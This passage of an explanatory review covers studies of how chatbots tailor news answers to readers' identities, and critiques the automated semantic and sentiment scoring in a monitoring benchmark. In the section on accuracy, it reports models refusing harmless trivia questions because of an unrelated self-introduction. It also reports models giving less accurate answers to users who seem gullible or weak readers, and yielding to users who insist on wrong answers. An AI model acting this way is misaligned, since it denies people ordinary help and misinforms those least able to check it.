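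| "I'm a student and I work in a hospital laboratory. How does the jobs report affect me?" | Whether a fact about the individual overrides the typical case |

Haque and colleagues used only the fourth kind of prompt for their main results, but they did compare news on topics such as jobs, immigration and healthcare with news about sports and weather, which should affect most groups similarly. Their score for how much the answers differed was 0.058 for the first set and 0.039 for the second. It was 0.023 when they replaced the identities with meaningless labels such as "Group A". The higher score for the first set suggests that models respond partly to what an event means for people, although the answers about sports and weather still varied two thirds as much.

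One of their examples, a story about an American football team's late comeback, shows some of that remaining variation. The instructions allowed a model to respond that a story did not affect the reader's group, and GPT-3.5 and Llama often did. DeepSeek wrote to one reader that football is popular in many Hispanic communities, and to another that the story fitted conservative values. Football may well be popular in those communities, but that doesn't give a Hispanic reader a greater stake in the result.

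Another weakness of the comparison is that a healthcare story counted as relevant for all 42 identities, whether or not it affected a particular group. The higher score could mean that models described the right consequences for patients and low earners, or that they had more stereotypes to draw on when the subject was healthcare.

Explicit labels such as "I am Y" probably also exaggerate how much answers differ between groups in ordinary use, where a chatbot may have only a reader's name to go on. When Tonneau and colleagues signalled race through a first name, the shifts in the answers for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for an explicit label. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* likewise found more bias with very explicit cues.

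### How to settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this by checking the consequences a model stresses for each group against independent data on who is affected. For the jobs report, the data could come from employment surveys and pension rules. Kantharuban and colleagues had independent data on where people live and study, and *Readable, Faithful, Used* had data on what groups think. None of the studies described here has checked news answers against data on who gains or loses from the event.

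Wohn and colleagues used a method that could be adapted for this purpose. They first measured how a model's advice changed when users said they had a stereotypical trait, such as poor social skills, or its opposite. They then tested the effect of saying "I am autistic", to check whether the model responded as if the user had stated the trait. The models did so only partly. The sizes of the two effects matched fairly well in some cases, including questions about familiar or new choices, but the average correlation for each model was only 0.01 to 0.33.

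For the jobs report, a researcher could put the same question to a model as three different readers. One says that she works in a shop or restaurant, one says that she doesn't, and one says only that she is a student. Let a, b and c be the shares of answers to these three readers that stress the cuts in shops and restaurants. The share of students whom the model implicitly treats as shop or restaurant workers is then roughly

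(c − b) / (a − b)

With invented values of a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and c = 0.7, the result is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The model answers as though 75% of students in the invented country worked, when the true share is 30%.

That gap alone would not prove that the model relies on a stereotype, since a short sentence about restaurant jobs can be worth including even if most students don't need it. Comparing students with a second group would make the test more informative. Suppose three in ten single parents also work in shops and restaurants, with similar wages and the same risk of losing their jobs, but the model's implied share for them is only 0.2. The stereotype of the student waitress might then explain the difference between the two groups, since material impact can't.

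Another good test would be to change the event. Suppose a second version of the report states that pensions rise with prices instead of average pay. A model that responds to material impact should stop telling the pensioner that the pay figure sets her next increase, while one that has merely learned to associate pensioners with pensions may keep the sentence. Researchers should also include events that don't particularly affect a group, such as the football match, where the stated consequences should be nearly the same for every reader.

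The same tests could cover readers who only hint at who they are. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 scenarios with matched dialogues that differ only in cues such as food or hobbies. The user never names a group, and the assistant's replies stay the same. Adding a question about the jobs report to the end of each dialogue would show whether a hint about the user's age is enough to change which consequences the model describes.

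Even good data would not settle whether a difference is fair. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the practice in American cities of denying minority groups housing and services outside certain areas. A chatbot that recommended Black users the neighbourhoods where Black people live today could match the census and still help preserve segregation. Similarly, a chatbot could accurately report that women hold most care-home jobs and then wrongly steer every woman towards one.

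Group data also can't show whether a model used what an individual said about herself. *Alignment by Stereotyping* recommends judging personalisation by how well it preserves differences between individuals rather than by how closely it matches a group's average. It also warns that systems with long memories could bring stereotypes back if they reduce past conversations to demographic summaries. For example, a chatbot might store that its user is "a student" but lose the detail that she works in a hospital laboratory.

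## What readers lose or gain when answers differ

Whether anyone is worse off when two answers differ depends on which facts each reader gets, whether the facts are correct, and what people feel, think or do after reading them. Knowing why the answers differ isn't enough to tell, because a difference that comes from a stereotype can be harmless, and someone can still lose a job because of one that comes from accurate data.

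### Which facts each reader gets

In an early test, *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich (2023) told ChatGPT-3.5 only that the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Lazovich then asked it to describe nine presidential candidates, 101 senators and 39 news outlets, without asking it to tailor the descriptions. ChatGPT answered each request 100 times for each party, and a program scored how positive the answers were. Nearly every candidate got more positive descriptions when the user belonged to the same party, and so did senators on average. Right-leaning outlets got much more positive descriptions for Republicans, while left-leaning outlets got only slightly more positive ones for Democrats.

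The starkest contrast is between two answers about Donald Trump. The one for a Democrat mentioned that the House of Representatives had impeached him twice and that he often made false statements. The one for a Republican mentioned neither. Lazovich chose these two because they were the least and most positive of the 200 answers about Trump. The extremes of any 200 answers will look very different, even if they all come from the same prompt. The study doesn't count how many answers for each party mentioned the impeachments, so it doesn't show whether Republicans usually missed that fact.

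The average differences are harder to dismiss, though they are about tone and come from a model more than three years old. Lazovich interpreted them as strong evidence of affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards people with opposing views. But the study did not test the answers on readers, so it can show only that ChatGPT wrote text that might increase such hostility.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested a later version, ChatGPT 4o, under conditions closer to ordinary use. Without naming a party, the researchers put four opinions (on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination) into ChatGPT's memory or its standing instructions, then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other topics. One question asked for three news articles from March 2025. They found no link between a user's opinions and the stories ChatGPT chose. The same account got mostly different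 stories on two days, so chance seems to have mattered more than politics.

The user's opinions influenced ChatGPT's reasons and proposals more. When asked how to improve America, it suggested stricter border control to the user whose standing instructions contained Republican views, and clean energy and electoral reform to the one with Democratic views. It told everyone that voter registration was necessary, but mentioned problems with the current system only to the Democratic user and a user who had given no opinions. That omission is similar to leaving the rise in unemployment out of the conservative's answer. However, it is only an example of what ChatGPT can do, because the researchers asked most questions just once in each condition. They also didn't check the answers for accuracy.

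A much larger test found the most variation on the job market, a subject close to the invented jobs report. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated every request for 100 invented people, describing each person's age, sex, work and personality in the prompt. They then scored how similar in meaning the answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average was 0.8656. Topic scores ranged from 0.7865 for the job market to 0.8953 for the leaders of the G7 countries. Vaccines had the second-lowest score, 0.8508. All 19 models scored lower on the job market than they did on average across topics.

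Banyas and colleagues suggest that models struggle to give reliable information on a topic as volatile and complex as the job market, but there are more innocent explanations. A request for five facts about the job market has thousands of good answers, far more than a request for five facts about G7 leaders. The prompts also described each person's work, which is more relevant to the job market than to any other topic on the list. If a nurse got a fact about hospital hiring and a lorry driver got one about freight, both may have been better off. The researchers also didn't measure how much the answers vary when the person stays the same. That variation could account for a good part of the difference, given how much ChatGPT's choice of news changed from one day to the next.

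A similarity score also can't show whether an answer is true. Gemma 3 4B, one of the models, gave one person the false answer that workers aged 55 to 64 hold the largest share of American jobs. A second person's answer was that older people's participation in the workforce was rising steadily, and a third's was that it had fallen sharply during the pandemic and was now recovering. The researchers treat the last two answers as contradictory, but both could be true of different periods, so only the first person clearly lost something.

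### Whether the facts stay correct

Questions with one correct answer make losses easier to identify. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, gave six models questions from five sets, which covered trivia, biomedical research, advanced science and statements about tables. Before each question, the user introduced themselves in a sentence or so. Some introductions suited the question, such as a trainee in the field asking about its pioneers. Others were random, such as a would-be shipbroker asking the same thing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models:

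| Model and questions | No introduction | Suitable introduction | Random introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3, biomedical | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, biomedical | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3, trivia | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, trivia | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 |

The models made these mistakes even though the researchers had told them to answer objectively. Without that instruction, the Claude models' results generally depended even more on the introduction.

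Many of the failures were refusals rather than false answers. In 868 of the 2,000 cases examined where a random introduction changed whether the answer was correct, the model said it didn't know. A Colombian swimmer who asked who invented the hovercraft was told that the question seemed unrelated to swimming. A safecracker who asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli (Greece) got a refusal to help with crime. Such replies are annoying, but readers can see that something has gone wrong and look elsewhere, whereas a confident wrong answer or an incomplete one gives them no warning.

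Some kinds of reader got less accurate answers than others. On a set of short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 31.5 percent correctly with no introduction, 16.0 percent when the user sounded sceptical and 14.5 percent when the user sounded gullible. In several tests, users who seemed to be weak readers also got fewer correct answers than those who seemed to be strong readers. For news, this would be among the most harmful differences a model could make, because the people least able to check an answer would get the least accurate one.

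Losses may be smaller with news, for two reasons. The later models in the study generally varied less, though Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 still lost three to four percentage points on the biomedical questions after a random introduction. Also, a chatbot answering a question about a jobs report will often have the report, or an article about it, to work from. In the closest equivalent in the study, where models checked a statement against a table in the prompt, a random introduction never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 3.2 points.

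Readers may also be wrong about the facts. Suppose the conservative is wrongly sure that unemployment fell in May. A model with more information about him might be more likely to agree. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested something similar with nine models and 999 multiple-choice questions on philosophy and law. The user insisted on a wrong answer to each question, which lowered the models' accuracy by about 15 points on average, whether or not the models also had a profile of the user's age, education, work and personality. The profile did not systematically make the models agree with the mistake more often. For one model, Mistral Small 3.2, it reduced agreement on the law questions from 67.8 to 57.2 percent.

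This finding and those of Akpinar and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A large part of the problem in the older study was that models declined to answer. In the newer study, models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't decline a question because it didn't suit the user. The newer profiles also contained no political views, so they can't show what happens when a user makes a mistake that a model associates with the user's party.

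The profiles did change how the models answered. When people asked for personal advice or a moral judgement, a model acting as judge rated the personalised reply more emotionally validating in about 65 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Personalised advice was also more likely to challenge the user's description of the problem. In debates, the judge rated the personalised reply more open to the user's position in about 70 percent of comparisons, but it counted words like "might" and "perhaps" as openness, so part of this difference was also in tone. Over ten rounds of argument, a profile alone didn't make the one model tested abandon its position more often. The model changed its position more often when the opponent's arguments drew heavily on personal experience.

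A model might tell a worried pensioner that her concern is understandable and still give her the right unemployment rate, so she would lose no facts. But Kelley and Riedl warn that people may mistake warmth for agreement. If the conservative reads "I can see why you feel that way" as confirmation that unemployment fell, he may still believe it after reading the correct figure in the next sentence.

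### What a slanted answer does to its reader

None of the tests so far involved readers. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) showed 225 Americans one version of an article about local emergency managers who no longer counted on federal help after a disaster. A fifth read the original. The others each read one of four AI rewrites, which used either neutral or highly emotional language and presented either several perspectives or one.

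The emotional language increased readers' disgust and anxiety. On a five-point scale, disgust averaged 2.62 for the original and 3.36 for both emotional versions. Anxiety averaged 2.84 for the original and 3.53 for the emotional version with one perspective. But readers hardly seemed to notice when perspectives were missing. On a seven-point scale for how far the arguments favoured one side, the one-sided versions scored 5.38 and 5.42, the balanced versions 5.27 and 5.53, and the original 5.33. Trust ratings differed just as little.

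This fits the worry that readers can't tell what an answer has left out, but careless participants could also explain it. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 written responses because they were copied, off-topic, very short or apparently written by AI, but they kept those participants' ratings. On average, participants also rated the article as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, which suggests that some were just picking high numbers.

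Later, the researchers told participants that AI had rewritten the article and showed them the original. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The two happened at almost the same time, so it's unclear which made participants more wary. This matters because a chatbot could disclose that it tailors its answers without showing anyone the other versions.

The experiment assigned the versions at random, which is a good way to find out how people in general react to slanted text. With audience-conditioned variation, however, each reader gets the version written for people like them. A conservative might be less upset by an emotional attack on taxes than the average reader, or angrier because he already agrees with it. An experiment on tailored news would have to give some readers the version meant for them and others the version meant for a different group.

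A slanted answer could also influence what people ask next. Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, had 600 Americans search for news six times in a row. Each time, they saw three headlines, picked one to read and typed another search. Some always saw the top three results. Others saw results filtered to favour headlines with one kind of frame, such as conflict, political strategy or human interest.

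The researchers estimate that the person's previous search accounted for about 65 percent of a new search's direction, and the headline they had just picked accounted for 35 percent. A headline's influence faded with each further search. People who saw headlines about conflict or strategy strayed further from the headline they had picked than people who saw the ordinary results did. New searches also had a modest tendency to bring up more headlines with the same frame, but this tendency didn't grow over the six rounds.

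If chatbot answers have a similar influence, a student whose answer leads with restaurant jobs would be a little more likely to ask about restaurants next and a little less likely to find out that hospitals are hiring. That could be a real loss for her, though the experiment suggests the effect would be brief. The experiment also can't show how much of the effect comes from framing, because the filter removed whole stories, so the groups differed in which events they read about as well as in how the events were presented.

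Neither experiment tested whether slanted news changes political opinions. An experiment that did could still fail to detect what readers lose, because their opinions can stay the same even when they are poorly informed. For example, a conservative who wants lower taxes could keep that view for weeks without learning that unemployment had risen.

### What readers might gain

There is even less evidence of benefits. The clearest gain in these studies is in accuracy. Three of the six models that Akpinar and colleagues tested did significantly better on the biomedical questions when users introduced themselves in a way that suited the question. The models showed little sign of a similar gain on the other question sets, and in a few cases accuracy fell. Still, a chatbot might explain pensions better to someone who says she draws one, if that detail leads it to the right rule.

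Tailoring should also make the news easier to understand. According to the model that graded its answers, Claude Sonnet 3.5 used simpler language and more examples for users who seemed to be weak readers, but no one checked whether people understood these answers better. The same users also sometimes got less accurate answers, so they might understand an explanation more easily but learn something false from it, such as the wrong unemployment rate.

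Some readers may want news that upsets them less. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants to imagine an AI that softened the language of a distressing story but kept the facts. Of those who answered, 29 percent would be entirely comfortable relying on it, 34 percent only if the summaries were clearly labelled, 25 percent only with human oversight, and about 9 percent not at all. It isn't clear that softening works, because in the same experiment people who read the neutral rewrites felt no less disgust or anxiety than people who read the original. The original was not very upsetting, though, so a war report might give a different result.

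Kelley and Riedl cite earlier research in which people trusted models more when the answers matched their own opinions. That trust helps a reader if the answer is accurate, but harms her if it is not, because she is less likely to check it.

None of the studies described here directly measured whether tailoring news answers to different audiences harms or helps readers. To do that, researchers would have to give similar people either a tailored or an untailored answer about the same event and then see who ended up better off. For example, they could give some pensioners and students a tailored explanation of a real jobs report and give others an untailored one. A week later, they could test whether each person knew the unemployment rate and what the report meant for them, and ask whether the students who wanted summer work had applied for any, and where. Until someone does this, claims that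 tailored news harms or helps its readers have to rely on evidence about trivia questions, headlines and rewritten articles.

### Losses that no single reader can see

Even that experiment would miss collective harm, because it tests people one at a time. The losses described so far have fallen on individual readers, such as the nurse who spends weeks applying to the wrong employers. Collective harm is damage to something people share, in this case a public record they can use to argue and make decisions together.

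An invented example shows why. Suppose there are eight facts worth knowing about the jobs report, and an answer has room for five. If everyone gets the same answer, the student and the pensioner learn the same five facts. If the answers are tailored, both learn the two basic figures on jobs and unemployment, and each also learns three facts that the other doesn't:

| | Same answer | Tailored answers |
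|---|---|---|
| Facts the student knows | 5 | 5 |
| Facts the pensioner knows | 5 | 5 |
| Facts they both know | 5 | 2 |
| Facts at least one of them knows | 5 | 8 |

If each reader took a quiz separately, their results would produce the first two rows and show no difference between them. The third row is the loss that worries people who want a common account of events, and the fourth is a possible gain that they tend to overlook. Between them, the two readers know more about the economy when their answers differ, but they benefit only if they talk to each other and each believes what the other says. A grandmother and granddaughter might easily do so, while a conservative and a progressive who distrust each other might dismiss every unfamiliar fact as propaganda.

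Tailored answers can push groups' opinions apart without changing the average. If they move conservatives one point in one direction and an equal number of progressives one point in the other, the gap between the groups grows by two points while the country's average opinion stays the same. No individual has changed much, and most would probably say they were happy with their answers. Researchers would have to compare the two groups to notice the change.

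Individual and collective harm can therefore occur separately. The second nurse loses a job opportunity even if every other reader in the country gets the same accurate account. The student and the pensioner can both be better informed about their own affairs and still be less able to discuss the economy with each other. Asking readers whether an answer was useful would reveal some of the individual harm but almost none of the collective harm.

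To measure collective harm, researchers would need to assign whole groups, rather than individuals, to receive either the same answers or tailored ones. Each group could then discuss a question such as whether the government should help restaurant workers, while the researchers record which facts the members agree on and whether anyone spots a mistake that appeared in only one person's answer. This would be expensive because each group counts as a single case, so the experiment would need many groups.

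The possible collective loss also depends on where else people get their news. The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 percent, which suggests that most people still get their news elsewhere. A student whose tailored answer leaves out the unemployment rate may hear it on the radio that evening. As more people rely on chatbots, fewer will come across the missing facts by accident, and the two figures that the student and the pensioner share will matter more.

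## How semantic distance and sentiment are scored

Readers cannot see how their answers differ from other people's, so someone else has to compare them. Because there are usually too many answers for people to read, researchers often have a program compute two kinds of score. Semantic distance measures how far apart two texts are after a program has turned each into a vector, a list of numbers. A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text's wording is.

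### The case for automated scoring

*GPF-LIVENEWS*, the test by Haque and colleagues, calls for 294 prompts about each news story, which makes 6,762 answers per story across the 23 models in their main results. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 225 hours, and the reader would forget the early ones before finishing. A popular chatbot writes millions of answers, so a person could read only a tiny share of them.

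The models and the news also keep changing. A company can update a model at any time, so a careful reading of a chatbot's answers in March may not describe its answers in June. Tests on last year's news are a poor guide to how a model frames today's, partly because a newer model may have seen last year's stories in training. A program can repeat the whole test on a new story the next day.

A simple scoring program also gives the same texts the same score every time, whereas human raters may disagree or get tired. Some patterns are too weak to notice in a handful of answers. If a model's wording were slightly gloomier for pensioners than for students, the difference might only show up in an average over thousands of answers.

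Other researchers have automated similar work for these reasons. Wang, Dörr and colleagues built the Media Bias Detector, which uses language models to label the political lean, tone and topics of hundreds of news articles a day. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) used three OpenAI models as a jury to detect framing in one-sentence summaries that 27 language models wrote of BBC articles. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a commercial test that estimates how a panel of experts would judge chatbots' handling of the news.

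### How GPF-LIVENEWS collects its answers

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take a fresh story from the BBC or Reuters.
2. They combine it with 42 identities and seven types of question, which gives 42 × 7 = 294 prompts. The identities cover six dimensions: gender and sexuality, socioeconomic position, geography, race and ethnicity, religion, and political orientation.
3. Each model answers all 294 prompts.
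4. A program sorts the answers into response bundles. Each bundle holds one model's answers to one question about one story, for all the identities in one dimension. There are 6 × 7 = 42 bundles per model and story, with an average of seven answers in each.
5. The program gives each bundle one semantic score and one sentiment score.

So a bundle might contain one model's answers about how the jobs report affects a Muslim, a Christian, a Hindu and so on. The program never compares the answer about a Muslim with the answer about a student, because "Muslim" and "student" belong to different dimensions.

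For the pilot, Haque and colleagues tried 26 models that were available in March 2026, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They got usable scores from 23 (nine from Anthropic, seven from Google and seven from OpenAI). They did 12 monitoring runs, one for each company on each of four batches of news. The runs produced 3,718 bundles with both scores, out of a possible 3,864.

It's hard to tell from the published counts how many stories the pilot covered. Each model could contribute at most 84 scores per batch, the number one story would produce, so there may have been only four stories, one per batch. But 1,260 of the 3,718 bundles concerned topics such as sports and weather. That is more than any one batch contained and fewer than any two combined, so at least one batch must have mixed topics. Either way, the pilot used a small sample of news.

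### Cosine distance

A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and two texts are similar in this sense if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the arrows measures this. For two vectors a and b,

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. When the numbers represent words, the distance runs from 0 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions to 1 for texts with no words in common. The length of a text makes no difference by itself, so an answer pasted twice in a row has a distance of 0 from the original.

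The semantic score of a bundle is the average distance over all pairs of answers in it:

D = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs)

A bundle of n answers has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so three answers have 3 pairs and seven answers have 21.

Some of this distance is chance. To estimate how much, Haque and colleagues gave models the same prompt with the same identity several times and measured how far apart those answers were. If N is this ordinary noise, the corrected score is

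D − N

Suppose a model answers the same question about the jobs report for a student, a pensioner and a nurse, and the distances between the answers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so D is 0.2. If repeated answers to the student alone differ by 0.15 on average, the change of reader could explain only the remaining 0.05. Using D alone would then overstate how much the model tailored its answers by a factor of four.

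### What TF-IDF compares

The score depends on how the program turns an answer into a vector. Haque and colleagues refer to an "embedding model", which usually means a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. But their appendix specifies that the main score uses TF-IDF, which counts words.

The letters stand for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". The program gives every word its own place in the vector and enters the number of times the text uses it, multiplied by a weight that is higher for rarer words. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a guide to a widely used programming library, gives the weight as

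ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1

where n is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of three texts, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 1, a word in two of them gets 1.29, and a word in only one gets 1.69.

Consider a bundle of three very short invented answers: "Unemployment rose in May", "Joblessness increased in May" and "Unemployment fell in May". "Unemployment rose" and "Unemployment fell" share three of their four words, so the cosine between them is

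(1² + 1² + 1.29²) / (1² + 1² + 1.29² + 1.69²) = 0.56

and the distance is 0.44. The same calculation gives these results:

| Pair of answers | How they are related | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment rose in May" and "Joblessness increased in May" | They mean the same | 0.72 |
| "Unemployment rose in May" and "Unemployment fell in May" | They contradict each other | 0.44 |

By this measure, the two answers that agree are much further apart than the two that contradict each other. Krishna (2026) explains in *Lecture 9* that when every word has its own dimension, even "motel" and "hotel" have no similarity. According to scikit-learn, word counts also ignore word order and lose most of the meaning carried by a text's structure. For example, "Taxes slowed hiring" and "Hiring slowed taxes" have identical word counts.

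Long answers are less extreme cases than four-word ones. An answer mostly about pensions will use different words from one mostly about summer jobs, so TF-IDF will often detect a change of subject. Haque and colleagues also recomputed the scores with a sentence encoder, a neural network meant to capture meaning. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82, and the same type of question ranked highest in both. TF-IDF is therefore a usable rough guide to which bundles differ most. It is less useful for differences that may consist of only a few words, such as whether the answer attributes slow hiring to taxes or to interest rates.

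### Sentiment with VADER

For sentiment, Haque and colleagues used VADER, a program designed for social media posts. To build its word list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) asked ten people to rate each of more than 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and kept just over 7,500 of them. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

VADER adds up the values of the words in a text after adjusting them by five rules:

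- Exclamation marks strengthen the total.
- A rated word in capitals counts for more if the rest of the text is not in capitals.
- Words such as "very" strengthen the next rated word, and words such as "slightly" weaken it.
- Words before "but" count for half, and words after it count for one and a half times as much.
- A negation such as "not" reverses the value and reduces it by about a quarter.

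The program then squeezes the total, s, into a range from −1 to 1. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, do this with the formula

compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

By this formula, "good" alone scores 0.44, "very good" 0.49 and "not good" −0.34.

On more than 4,000 tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.881 with the average rating of 20 people, almost the same as the 0.888 for a single human rater. VADER is also fast, and anyone can read its word list and rules to see why a text got its score. These are good reasons to use it in a test that has to score thousands of answers.

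But a chatbot's answer is much longer than a tweet. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* recommends the compound score as a measure for "a given sentence", and vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* mentions a demonstration that splits longer texts into sentences first. Scoring a whole answer at once causes two problems.

Every rated word adds to the total, so the scores of long answers cluster near the ends of the scale. A total of 10 gives a score of 0.93 and a total of 20 gives 0.98, so an answer with twice as much positive wording scores hardly any higher. Near the middle, small changes in the total have a large effect on the score. Totals of −2 and 2, which a couple of words could separate, give scores 0.92 apart.

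The rule about "but" also gives odd results in long texts, because the code by Hutto and colleagues finds the first "but" and applies the rule to everything on either side of it. One "but" in the opening paragraph of the pensioner's answer would increase the weight of every rated word after it.

Haque and colleagues were not interested in whether an answer is positive or negative overall. They wanted to know how much the tone changes between readers, and they summarise this in two ways:

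range = highest score in the bundle − lowest score in the bundle

mean absolute deviation = average distance of the scores from the bundle's mean

Suppose the answers to the student, the pensioner and the nurse have sentiment scores of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. The range is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. The mean is about 0.17, and the scores differ from it by about 0.43, 0.07 and 0.37, so the mean absolute deviation is about 0.29. The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, while the deviation uses all three. The range also tends to be wider in larger bundles, because an extra answer can widen it but never narrow it.

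The results contain a single average called "sentiment disparity", and the appendices don't specify which of the two statistics it is. It is probably the range. A mean absolute deviation can't be more than half the range, so if the overall average of 0.513 were a deviation, the average range would have to be more than 1, which is over half the scale.

### Which answers differed most

The type of question made a clear difference to the semantic scores and almost none to the sentiment scores:

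| Type of question | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Which policies or actions affect the reader | 0.072 | 0.510 |
| Whether the story reinforces stereotypes | 0.053 | 0.503 |
| How the story affects the reader | 0.052 | 0.514 |
| Why the story is significant | 0.051 | 0.513 |
| How it affects the reader's community | 0.045 | 0.521 |
| How the reader should feel | 0.040 | 0.517 |
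| How it fits the reader's values | 0.040 | 0.517 |

Questions about policies and actions scored highest for all three companies, which makes sense because the practical consequences of a policy differ between people. It is more surprising that questions about feelings scored low and did not produce more variation in sentiment than the others.

The dimensions of identity also differed mainly in their semantic scores:

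| Dimension | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 0.070 | 0.522 |
| Socioeconomic position | 0.055 | 0.519 |
| Geography | 0.050 | 0.511 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.049 | 0.511 |
| Religion | 0.040 | 0.516 |
| Political orientation | 0.039 | 0.502 |

The average was highest, at about 0.09, for policy questions from readers in different places, and lowest, at 0.026, for questions about values from readers of different religions.

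Political orientation scores lowest here, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that ideology changed models' answers more than any other attribute they tested. The results may differ partly because they measured which side an answer took, while TF-IDF measures which words it used. "Many conservatives would welcome the tax cut" and "Many progressives would oppose the tax cut" share five of their seven words. The low score is therefore weak evidence that a reader's politics make little difference.

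Among the models with the most complete results, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the lowest semantic score (0.031), followed by GPT-5 (0.032) and GPT-5.2 (0.033). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the highest (0.081), followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.076) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.073). Google had models at both ends of the range, so its average (0.056) doesn't describe either end well. OpenAI (0.041) and Anthropic (0.052) had lower averages, but the three companies' margins of error overlap.

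Some models' scores also depended heavily on which news they were explaining. The standard deviation between batches was 0.041 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half its average score, compared with 0.004 for GPT-5.2. With only four batches, one unusual story could account for a deviation as large as Gemini's. Haque and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as a permanent ranking.

The researchers also ran a smaller test of 41 models on up to nine stories. Semantic scores ranged from 0.026 for Phi-3 14B to 0.134 for Gemma 7B. Many of these models answered questions about only one story, and the researchers treat the results as exploratory.

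Haque and colleagues also use hypothetical scores to show how someone could interpret a story's profile. They suppose that a BBC story about the US jobs report produced scores of 0.084 for policy questions from readers in different places and 0.031 for questions about values from readers of different religions.

### What the controls show

A semantic score of 0.05 means little without something to compare it with. Haque and colleagues report several controls in an appendix:

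| Prompts | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| With real identities | 0.050 | 0.513 |
| With real identities, reworded | 0.048 | 0.511 |
| With meaningless labels such as "Group A" | 0.023 | 0.501 |
| With no identity | 0.018 | 0.496 |
| The same prompt and identity, repeated | 0.014 | 0.492 |

The semantic results are fairly encouraging for the method, because rewording the prompts hardly changed the score, while removing the identities reduced it by nearly two thirds. The average in the top row does not seem to include the correction for noise, because the researchers repeated prompts for only 504 bundles. Subtracting the noise gives 0.050 − 0.014 = 0.036.

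The sentiment results are much less encouraging, because repeated answers to the same reader varied 96 percent as much in tone as answers to different readers. Haque and colleagues conclude from the flat sentiment scores that models change what they emphasise more than their emotional tone. That may be true, but the scores would look much the same if VADER were too erratic on long answers to detect a change in tone. Scores from a second sentiment program, based on a neural network, correlated at 0.79 with VADER's, so the two sets of scores agree to some extent about which bundles vary. But both programs score the same answers, so their scores could agree even if the variation were mostly chance.

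The control with meaningless labels may also make the semantic results look better than they are. A model often repeats the reader's label in its answer, as in "For Muslims, this report means...", and each label then counts as a rare word. Suppose seven answers contain the same 100 words, each used once, and differ only because each also mentions its own reader's label once. In a collection of seven texts, a word that appears in one of them has a weight of ln(8 / 2) + 1 = 2.39. The distance between any two of the answers is then

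2.39² / (100 + 2.39²) = 0.054

This is slightly more than the average semantic score in the pilot, although the answers are otherwise identical.

"Group A" and "Group B" don't have this effect if the program uses the default settings of scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, which ignore one-character words and so reduce both labels to "group". Part of the gap between 0.050 and 0.023 could therefore come from models repeating the words "Muslim" or "Hispanic" instead of explaining the story differently. Using labels such as "Group Red" and "Group Blue", or deleting the labels from all the answers before scoring them, would have been a better control.

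### How the prompts affect the scores

The models' standing instruction to describe the impact on demographic groups probably raised the semantic scores in general. It may also have affected the comparison between models, since a model that follows instructions closely would tailor its answers more and score higher. A model that ignored the instruction would seem more consistent, even if the two behaved identically for ordinary readers.

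Errors in the answers can also raise the scores. For the story about the football team's comeback, one model's answer to a Hispanic reader included the claim that the story "does not reinforce stereotypes about conservatives". Haque and colleagues attribute this error to a mix-up between prompt templates and acknowledge that it adds artificial variation. Such a mistake affects the semantic score in the same way as any other difference in wording.

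Like the similarity score that Banyas and colleagues used, these scores don't show whether an answer is true. If a model told the student that unemployment was 4.2 percent and the pensioner that it was 4.4 percent, one wrong digit would barely affect the distance between their answers. If it gave both the same wrong figure, the distance would not change at all.

### Choosing which answers to read

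Haque and colleagues describe their scores as a way to select cases for people to read, not as a verdict on fairness. Nobody systematically read and labelled the answers in the pilot, so it can't show how many of the high-scoring bundles contained a stereotype, a useful detail about pensions or just a repeated label.

The selection could still save reviewers a great deal of work. If they had time for 5 percent of the 3,718 bundles, they would read about 186, or roughly 1,300 answers. The correlation between TF-IDF and the sentence encoder was 0.82, so the two methods would put somewhat different bundles at the top of the list. Reviewers could take the highest-scoring bundles from both.

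## Why the scores cannot say which differences are unfair

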